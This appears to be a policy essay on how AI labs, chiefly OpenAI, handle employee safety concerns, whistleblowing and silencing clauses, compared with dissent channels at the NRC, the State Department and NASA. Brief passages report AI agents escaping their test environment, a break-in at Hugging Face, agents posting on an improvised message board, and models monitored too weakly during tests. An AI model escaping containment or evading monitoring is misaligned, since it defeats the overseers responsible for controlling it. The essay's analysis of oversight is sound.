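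In their letter, which they made public on 8 October, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. The research leaders replied publicly the next day. According to Financial Express, they said that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private and did not want a public exchange.

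A company may have good legal reasons for saying so little, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. But the three had already published their own versions, and without a specific allegation nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two accounts. The company's agreement with the letter's recommendations is also little help in judging its motives because, as thezvi argues, OpenAI would have expressed support for them whether or not it meant it.

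Balesni has raised a possibility other than misconduct or reprisal. He says in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer.

### Congress and the months since

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the first report that it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it would not fire people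 who share safety information.

The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. No answer appears to be public, though the company may have replied privately. A letter from members of the minority party cannot compel a reply.

California sued OpenAI in November for losing control of AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticising an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the case goes far enough, the state could obtain records of how managers handled internal warnings.

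OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research partly meets the researchers' request for clear rules. Apollo is one of OpenAI's new embedded assessors (outside evaluators with continuing access to a company's staff, models or records). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. This rule is much clearer than the position Korbak describes, but it would not help an employee who wanted to talk without OpenAI knowing.

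Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid of raising safety concerns and of talking to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which behaviour to avoid, so cautious ones may avoid raising concerns or talking to outsiders at all.

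### What a written procedure would have settled

OpenAI and the three could both be right about the rules. OpenAI refers to "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three say they acted within the working norms of the time, and that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. A general rule against sharing secrets can be clear without settling whether Korbak may discuss METR's work with METR's own contractor on Signal.

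He could have learned this from a written procedure for outside contact that listed the people he could talk to, the apps he could use and the subjects he had to leave out. When Anthropic announced in October that it would give METR staff employee-like access, it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee might think these exceptions too broad, but she would know about them before she spoke.

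An email naming the document, the recipient and the app would also have recorded what Balesni's permission covered, leaving much less to argue about. If someone gave him permission in a meeting, he and the company could honestly remember it differently.

Balesni's account shows why keeping senior people informed is weaker protection than it seems. An executive who knows about a conversation has not necessarily approved it, and he may not realise that the employee is relying on his silence. Once a leak inquiry begins, the security team may not ask him, and he has a reason to remember giving less approval than he seemed to give at the time.

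A disciplinary procedure could have required OpenAI to put each allegation in writing, hear the employee's response and have a director review the result. Korbak and Balesni had both argued internally about outside access or the design of models, so a reviewer who had not been involved in those arguments would have been useful even if every allegation was true. The letter mentions a rumour that the three had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at the company raised this with them, so they could not respond. With a written list of allegations, they would have known whether it included the memo.

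The three seem to have begun with ordinary discussion, as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy asks. Their public accounts do not mention a report to the Compliance team. If Korbak had also sent Compliance a short note in August saying that METR's access was too narrow, he would have had a dated record of a safety concern from before the leak inquiry, though the note would not have excused a breach of confidentiality.

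Some of the dispute would remain under any procedure, because it concerns whether Korbak broke a rule, and the disappearing messages may have removed the best evidence either way. Korbak reasonably calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they meant that OpenAI couldn't check everything he had sent and he couldn't prove that it was harmless.

A procedure would not reveal motive either. A company can enforce a genuine rule strictly against employees it wants to remove and overlook the same conduct in others. To test for that, an investigator would need to know how many other OpenAI employees used Signal for work and what happened to them.

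The evaluator could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she proposes asking a friend at an outside testing organisation how long a hacking test should last, and her manager says, "Sure, ask them." She would be wise to get that permission in writing and to ask through a company-approved system.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI also involved both an internal warning and an alleged leak. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

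Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its models or key research secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members, who then pressed management about security. He said that human resources formally warned him for going to the board, and that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

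He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He says he checked it for anything sensitive, then sent it to three outside researchers for comments.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. The two sides agree that he raised concerns and that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but they disagree about which led to his dismissal. Both could have contributed, since managers may be less forgiving of a mishandled document when the employee has already irritated them by writing to the board.

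If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his memo got past the steps at which most concerns fail, because the directors received it in his own words and acted on it. But management learned who had sent it, and no rule clearly allowed employees to write to a director without asking first. An anonymous channel to the board might have protected him, unless the people who had already read the memo recognised it.

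thezvi suggests that the case may have influenced the dismissals of 2026, because giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason had made OpenAI look worse. This is speculation. If it is right, though, the company had an incentive to tell Korbak and his colleagues less, which made it harder for them to answer.

Some disputed dismissals do not involve a leak. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Whichever of them is right, a procedure for safety concerns would not have decided a discrimination complaint.

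### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also silence people who have not been dismissed. A non-disparagement clause can restrict more speech than a confidentiality agreement because it covers true criticism that reveals nothing secret.

Dismissals and silencing clauses can affect internal channels, even though neither normally stops the evaluator from telling her manager that a test was too short. A manager has more reason to answer an employee who could leave and speak publicly. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, makes the similar argument that the possibility of leaving an organisation can make a complaint more effective. If the evaluator has signed away her right to criticise the company, her manager has less reason to answer her. Such clauses also stop people who have left from publicly warning her colleagues that a channel doesn't work.

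Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Vox reported that month that those who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, and that those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, told people he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

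Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat still made Kokotajlo believe that he had to choose between his equity and his freedom to speak. The company said that it voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees that same month, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports.

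In July 2024, after the withdrawal, OpenAI whistleblowers made public a complaint to the SEC alleging that the company's severance, confidentiality and employment agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. According to Whistleblower Network News, a group of senators asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could punish people for speaking up.

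Senator Chuck Grassley then asked for the documents, which his office said it had already requested in July and had not yet received from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had updated its agreements and that its whistleblowing policy protected the right to go to any government agency. It may well have made all the necessary changes, but an employee or senator could confirm that only by reading the contracts.

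In his letter, Grassley cited a case much like the evaluator's. The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into a single week to meet a launch date in May 2024, although employees had objected to the schedule. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The employees' objection had reached people who could have changed the date, but the launch went ahead. The restrictive agreements could have made it harder for anyone who left because of the launch to tell the public why, though they were not the reason the objection failed.

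Employees can still face pressure to keep quiet after a company removes a silencing clause. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

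More than two years after OpenAI dropped its clauses, staff at Google DeepMind in London found a similar clause in their contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said she could not, in principle, criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, who had quit earlier that month, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it forbade "any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures.

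Colleagues began checking their contracts, and some found the same wording. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on a Washington Post report, describes a discussion among dozens of staff on an internal messaging platform. Some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the restriction ends when they leave. People already under contract kept the old wording, and new hires still can't disparage the company while they work there. According to NDTV, current staff want Google to remove the clause completely from existing contracts as well.

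Google's new terms became known nine days after Kirsch published the clause, but publicity may not have caused the change. Kirsch says he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. Google did not give a date for the new terms, so it may already have been working on them, perhaps partly because of his disclosure. If the company had told him in September that it was revising them, he would have had less reason to publish the clause.

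Google said staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. But the employees who spoke to the Post wanted to tell the public how AI might affect them, which they couldn't do through an internal channel.

### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may have had a more ordinary reason, such as reusing an old template that nobody had reviewed, but the clause could still intimidate a worried employee.

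The words "to the extent that" mean she would have to judge, before a court had ruled, whether her criticism counted as a protected disclosure. The clause can't stop a protected disclosure, but it might still cover criticism that falls short of one. A former employee may be safe if she publishes evidence that a model endangers people, but not if she writes that Google should not work with armies, unless she can point to a danger or a breach of law. British law also sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer.

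Defending a lawsuit could also be expensive, even if she were certain to win. Suppose, for illustration, that she sees a 3% chance of Google suing her and expects her defence to cost £100,000. Her expected cost is 0.03 × £100,000 = £3,000. For someone with £50,000 in savings, the small chance of ruin may matter more than the average. But most of the benefit of her warning would go to other people. If fifty colleagues made the same calculation and kept quiet, the clause would have kept them silent without a court ever ruling on whether it was valid.

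The executive's assurance lowers the 3%, possibly by a lot. A former employee could also cite it in her defence if Google sued anyway. But the company could change its policy. She would then be relying on an internal message that she may no longer be able to open, whereas she would have an amended contract in her own files.

### The concerns nobody hears about

All these cases became public because someone lost a job, resigned or complained. A concern is less likely to become public when a manager listens and orders more testing. Public disputes are therefore a biased sample of what happens to concerns, and they could make the handling of concerns look either worse or better than it is.

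Suppose one company receives 200 safety concerns in a year and resolves 198 to everyone's satisfaction, while the other two become public disputes. Another company receives only 20, because its staff are afraid, and also has two public disputes. Newspapers would report two cases at each company, but one concern in 100 ended badly at the first and one in ten at the second, not counting the concerns staff never raised.

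The number of known cases at OpenAI does not show that it treats people worse than its rivals do, because journalists follow it closely and its employees have long criticised it in public. Non-disparagement clauses distort the comparison further, since anyone who obeys one leaves no sign of it. Kirsch signed his in 2024, but such clauses at DeepMind became widely known only through two resignations in October 2026.

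One internal warning at OpenAI became public only because of a later break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

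If the models had stayed inside their test environment, reporters would have had little reason to ask who had objected. The two employees would have looked like people who had lost a disagreement about a schedule. The evaluator's objection would probably look the same to outsiders if her company launched on time and nothing went wrong.

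## Results of dissent channels in other fields

No one can know whether a formal channel for technical disagreement would have made OpenAI's executives listen to the two employees who warned them about monitoring. But other organisations have run such channels for decades, and some of the results are public.

*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), written for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares the dissent channels at six US government agencies. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear a dissenting opinion. Others, mostly at agencies where the disagreements are technical, require somebody to investigate and reach a conclusion, which is what the evaluator needs.

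Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public cases in which a dissent changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. Many federal employees called the channels a waste of time. Successes may be less likely to become public, as at AI companies.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its staff can file a Differing Professional Opinion against an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. They should normally try to settle the matter informally first. If that fails, the directive that the NRC (2023) issued in July 2023 sets out these steps:

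1. The employee sends a written statement to a programme manager, who has 10 business days to screen it and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
2. Within 10 more business days, the manager sets up a panel, normally of three, in consultation with the employee, the head of the Office of Enforcement and whoever will decide the case. The employee can propose members, and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair can't be the employee's boss or that boss's own superior.
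3. The panel agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee, then investigates and reports within 75 business days. It should ignore the employee's motives.
4. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides within 30 business days and must give reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.

These targets add up to 135 business days, a little over six months. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

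The NRC's process is fairly independent during the panel's investigation, but much less so at the decision stage. At the evaluator's company, the equivalent would be three experts studying her test logs and reporting to the head of product. He could reject their advice, but he would have to explain why in writing, and she could appeal to his superior. OpenAI's policy on safety concerns doesn't give her a say in who reviews her concern, promise her written reasons for the decision, or offer her an appeal.

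The NRC also retains case files for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website, so employees can see how earlier disputes ended. The person who filed a case can ask for its public release, but management decides what to publish. Someone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager acting as a go-between, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous opinions.

Michael Peck's case shows that an employee who loses can still make the NRC answer his argument. Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2013 he argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand the shaking that a newly discovered fault nearby might cause. The panel, the deciding manager and finally the executive director all disagreed with him, and the plant kept running, but outside seismologists could read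 both his argument and the NRC's answer.

### Fear of reprisal at the NRC

In a 1994 survey, 25% of NRC employees who responded thought the climate for using the agency's dissent process was favourable, and 40% thought it was not. Some believed that filing an opinion was "suicidal to your career". A review panel later recommended adding an appeal and taking steps to reduce fear of retaliation, according to slides from the NRC (2002).

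Later surveys appear in an internal study that the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The table shows the share of employees who agreed with three statements.

| Statement | Earlier survey | 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
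| Management actively seeks to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The improvement on the first two statements is large, but nearly all of it came before 2009. The surveys can't separate the effect of the formal process from that of other changes at the agency.

In 2015 about 62% of employees were willing to file a Differing Professional Opinion or use a related process for objecting to drafts. About 15% were unwilling, and 82% of that group, or about 12% of everyone who answered (0.15 × 0.82), gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. The agency did not ask undecided employees what held them back.

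People who had filed were more pessimistic. Many told the agency that they had received lower performance ratings, lost work or missed chances for promotion. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* quotes a finding that every respondent in one group had suffered a negative consequence. The agency blacked out the number of respondents because so few people had filed that the figure might identify them. The group may therefore have been only a handful of people.

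Some evidence goes beyond what employees believed. In a 2010 audit, the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, confirmed that several people who objected to drafts had received lower ratings in the next period. The auditors could not show that the objections had caused this.

Renee Pedersen, who wrote the internal study, had managed the programme for many years. She concluded that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment", in which several people or groups are afraid to raise concerns. A critic of the agency interpreted her evidence differently in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). Pedersen's caution about the amount of actual reprisal seems right. She also argued that perceived reprisal matters as much as actual reprisal, which is hard to dispute for a channel that works only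 if people volunteer to use it.

### The attempt to make it faster

A six-month review would be useless to the evaluator, and such delays frustrated the NRC too. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026) that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many were not very significant for safety. Staff file a differing opinion or formally object to a draft about ten times a year or less. That is at most roughly one case a year for every 280 employees, based on the 2,800 or so surveyed by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). The low rate could mean that staff settle most disagreements in conversation, or that they are afraid to file.

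In March 2026 the agency cut its target time for handling a differing opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff who review a case now work on nothing else until they finish. The agency also cut its target for objections to drafts from 59 business days to between 11 and 15, and two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

The evaluator would be objecting to a launch that did not yet have final approval, so her case is closer to an objection to a draft. She has five working days. Even the trial cases took slightly longer than that, but an AI company could probably save a few more days by choosing reviewers before any dispute arises.

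The NRC saves time partly by ranking disputes by their importance for safety and putting less effort into minor ones. That is sensible when both sides agree on how important the issue is, but the evaluator and the head of product disagree about that. If whoever ranks the evaluator's concern thinks the missing six days are minor, she will get only a brief review because the ranking has already decided the disputed question against her. She would need a way to challenge the ranking.

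### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats can use the Dissent Channel to tell the secretary of state that a foreign policy is wrong. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary, runs the channel. When the State Department first allowed formal dissent in 1971, nobody had to act on it. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* recounts that an association of younger officers objected to this, and in 1972 the department made the Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling messages.

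According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the office must acknowledge a message within two working days and send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. This is a firmer commitment than OpenAI makes to people who raise safety concerns. But the office does not appoint a panel or investigate who is right, and its reply need not persuade the dissenter. The Dissenter, summarising Van Schooten and Schwellenbach's findings, reports that dissenters commonly receive answers that don't engage with their arguments.

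Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. Most messages stay classified for decades, so most of the best-known ones were leaked or later obtained by historians.

The most famous dissent message in the US State Department predates the department's formal Dissent Channel. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul in Dhaka, let his staff send a telegram condemning their government's failure to oppose the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon did not change his policy, and the administration soon recalled Blood. Berndt and Holzer credit the telegram with winning support inside the department and helping to create the channel.

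In 2016, 51 diplomats urged President Obama to use military force against the Syrian government. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them and reportedly sympathised, but Obama did not order the strikes they wanted. The following year, more than 1,000 State Department employees objected to President Trump's ban on entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. Trump's press secretary said publicly that they "should either get with the program or they can go".

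The case most like the evaluator's was a forecast. In a July 2021 cable, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell about a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. The day after the cable, the US government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with it, but such flights take time to arrange, so officials had probably been planning them already. It is therefore hard to say what difference the cable made.

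Berndt and Holzer say that leaders have adapted policies and changed timetables after reading dissent messages, and that some messages influenced how leaders approached the same problem years later. However, Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent examples are classified. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public messages that dissents may rarely affect policy.

The Policy Planning Staff's closeness to the secretary helps get messages read but also makes the channel depend on political appointees. The Dissenter reports that Brian Hook, who oversaw the channel early in the first Trump administration, removed a career employee from her job for political reasons, according to the department's inspector general. Hook denied doing anything improper. The case did not involve a dissent message, but a diplomat considering one might reasonably have hesitated to send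 it to his office.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

NASA's safety staff depended on the programme they were supposed to check. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted military images of the wing to look for damage, but mission managers did not obtain them. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

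One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email saying the refusal to seek images bordered on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to the managers, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but had not challenged the managers' reasoning or given worried engineers another way to be heard. The shuttle programme paid for much of the work of the people who were supposed to check it. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the board found that this office did not directly control the shuttle programme's safety staff.

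The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up before shuttles flew again in 2005, and later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff with their own lines of command.

A launch in July 2006 tested the new arrangement. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

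The safe return does not show that Griffin was right. But he made the decision under his own name, knowing that two senior people disagreed and why. In 2003, by contrast, much of the engineers' worry never reached anyone with the power to act on it.

For an AI company, the most useful part of this arrangement is the control over exceptions. If someone outside the product department set the length of each safety test, the head of product would have to ask permission to skip the missing six days, and the evaluator would not have to persuade anyone to run them. If nobody replied to the request, the test would continue.

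### Why pilots report to NASA

NASA also runs a channel for people who don't work for it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood when they could safely descend and crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake a few weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

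The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party with technical knowledge but no power to punish, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA analysts read each report, contact the reporter if they need details, and return the part of the form that identifies him or her. They then remove identifying details from the report, add it to a database, and send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total has passed two million.

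Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record a pilot's violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported it to NASA within 10 days. It also can't use the report itself against her. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and the FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was unintentional and her first in five years. These limits probably make the immunity easier to defend in public, because a pilot can't use it to excuse deliberate recklessness.

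The number of reports shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but doesn't measure how many crashes the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, an increase can mean more danger or more willingness to report. Flying in the United States has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training.

AI companies could adopt other fields' practice of sending reports to a neutral recipient. When OpenAI's team noticed agents posting on an improvised message board, other companies running similar tests would have benefited from knowing. A shared reporting system could have warned them without naming OpenAI, provided its operator had no role in enforcing AI law.

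Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models, whereas American aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots. An expert who read about an unusual test might easily guess whose it was. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes or hazards they have encountered, and protection from a fine gives them a good reason to do so. The evaluator wants to challenge a superior's decision, so she needs protection from her employer, which neither NASA nor the FAA offers, and adding her report to a database would not delay her company's launch.

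### What hotline studies measure

Most large companies rely on hotlines, and researchers have much more data on them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied well over a million reports from employees of about a thousand publicly traded US companies. The reports came from NAVEX, the contractor that also supplies Anthropic's system.

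Researchers compared how heavily each company's staff used its internal reporting system with the company's later lawsuits and government fines, allowing for differences such as size. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and fines, and to pay less. An increase of one standard deviation in use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

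This is good evidence against the common assumption that a company with many reports must have many problems. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A company whose managers listen will probably get more reports and also treat people better in other ways, so it might have had fewer lawsuits than other companies even without the hotline. Nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random, and all the companies were customers of one supplier.

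In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested whether company hotlines work by contacting nearly 250 of them with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth had an obstacle, such as a phone number or web page that didn't work. Any AI company could repeat this test on its own hotline in an afternoon, and a staff member could do it without accusing anybody.

Some newer research comes closer to showing cause and effect, though it concerns complaints to a regulator. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied US states that raised unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits made losing a job less costly, and workers responded by filing more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. A well-paid AI researcher with several job offers may therefore be more willing to speak up than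 a contractor who tests the same model for an hourly wage.

Supporters of hotlines often say that tips uncover far more fraud than audits do, citing the *Report to the Nations*, which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, publishes every two years. The 2024 edition covers 1,921 frauds, of which tips uncovered 43%, internal audits 14% and outside auditors 3%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered a little more than a fifth of the frauds.

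The association compiles these figures by asking its members to describe a case they have investigated. The 43% is therefore a share of discovered frauds that a fraud examiner investigated, not of all fraud, and nobody knows how much fraud goes undiscovered. The examiners are not a random sample. Many tips also arrive by email or in person, so the figure does not measure how much fraud hotlines catch.

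Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a smaller gap in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), which covered 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which frauds researchers count.

### Outside oversight

Outside scrutiny helps keep government agencies honest in how they run their dissent channels. The NRC's study of reprisal became public because a critic requested it under freedom of information law, which doesn't apply to private companies. In September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the agency for every differing opinion and formal objection staff had filed about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, along with management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave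 the agency 15 days to reply. The two senior Democrats cannot easily force an answer while their party is in the minority, but they knew which records to request because the agency has to keep them.

Outsiders can apply similar pressure to a private company if a regulator has the power to inspect it. In 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that employees in two departments at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (The National, 2026) reports that the NRC wrote to the plant's private owner, Holtec, which said it was acting on the findings.

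The inspectors could act before anyone lost a job. They found no rule violations and no significant safety problem at the plant, so they were treating fear itself as something to correct. The letter did not stop Holtec's work to restart the reactor, and opponents of the restart thought the agency was too lenient, but the owner had to respond to a public finding about two specific departments. No AI regulator is known to inspect companies in this way.

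### Fraud and forecasts

The evidence on hotlines does not apply well to the evaluator's concern. An investigator can usually confirm a fraud, but the evaluator is making a forecast, and it may still be hard to tell who was right after the launch.

Suppose she puts the chance of serious harm from a launch at 5%, while the head of product puts it at 1%. A director who trusts them equally gives each a 50% chance of being right. If the launch causes no such harm, her chance of being right falls only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. After 20 similar launches without harm, it would still be about 30%. That would be too little evidence to settle the argument, and one bad launch in the meantime could have caused serious harm.

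So a company can't judge its channel for safety concerns by counting how many turned out to be true, as it might with fraud reports. It could instead check whether someone with the right skills read the logs, whether the evaluator got written reasons before the launch, and what happened to her career afterwards. It could also give a sample of old cases to reviewers who don't know how the launches went, and ask whether they would have run the other six days.

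## Whether a working group can replace a formal procedure

A working group could probably discuss the evaluator's four-day test with her better than a compliance office could, so a company might want the group to replace the office. Few people would trust the group to handle fraud or harassment, so the more serious proposal is partial replacement, in which the working group receives and judges safety concerns and the formal procedure handles everything else.

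### The case for partial replacement

Supporters can argue that most safety concerns are disagreements about risk, not reports of wrongdoing, and that colleagues can judge such disagreements better than lawyers. People also risk less by starting a discussion than by making an accusation, so more concerns should surface while there is still time to act.

It is plausible that most safety concerns at leading AI companies are about risks rather than violations, but this is a guess, because none of these companies has published a count by type. Hindustan Times reports that Korbak, Balesni and Wang warned OpenAI about designs that could make models more capable but harder to control. That is a concern about risk, and a procedure built around violations has little to offer someone who raises it. The law has a similar gap. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible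 Innovation, told Transformer that treating such risks as a public health matter could still leave out less familiar ones, such as the persuasive power of AI.

Other concerns combine a question that a working group could debate with one that needs an investigation. Ayag reports in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* that one employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process". A working group could have debated the remark about the party, which concerns priorities. The other remark suggests that OpenAI didn't follow its own testing rules, which the company denied. To settle that, somebody would have needed the test records and the authority to question managers.

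The evaluator doesn't know which kind of concern she has until she learns why the test stopped and what the launch documents say about it. Even if 95 concerns in 100 were disagreements, the other five could include a falsified safety record.

The claim about colleagues' judgement is stronger. A researcher who has run hacking tests can tell from the logs whether a model was still improving on the fourth day, which a lawyer usually can't. But reading logs takes time as well as skill. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.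 A working group that meets for an hour between its members' other duties would do worse.

Colleagues also have a stake in the answer. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions Anthropic has set for outsiders who evaluate its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Most working groups would have the expertise and perhaps the access, but their members draw a salary from the company, often own shares in it, and can't publish what they find. Anthropic's reasons for wanting independence apply to its own staff too, although it didn't write these conditions for them.

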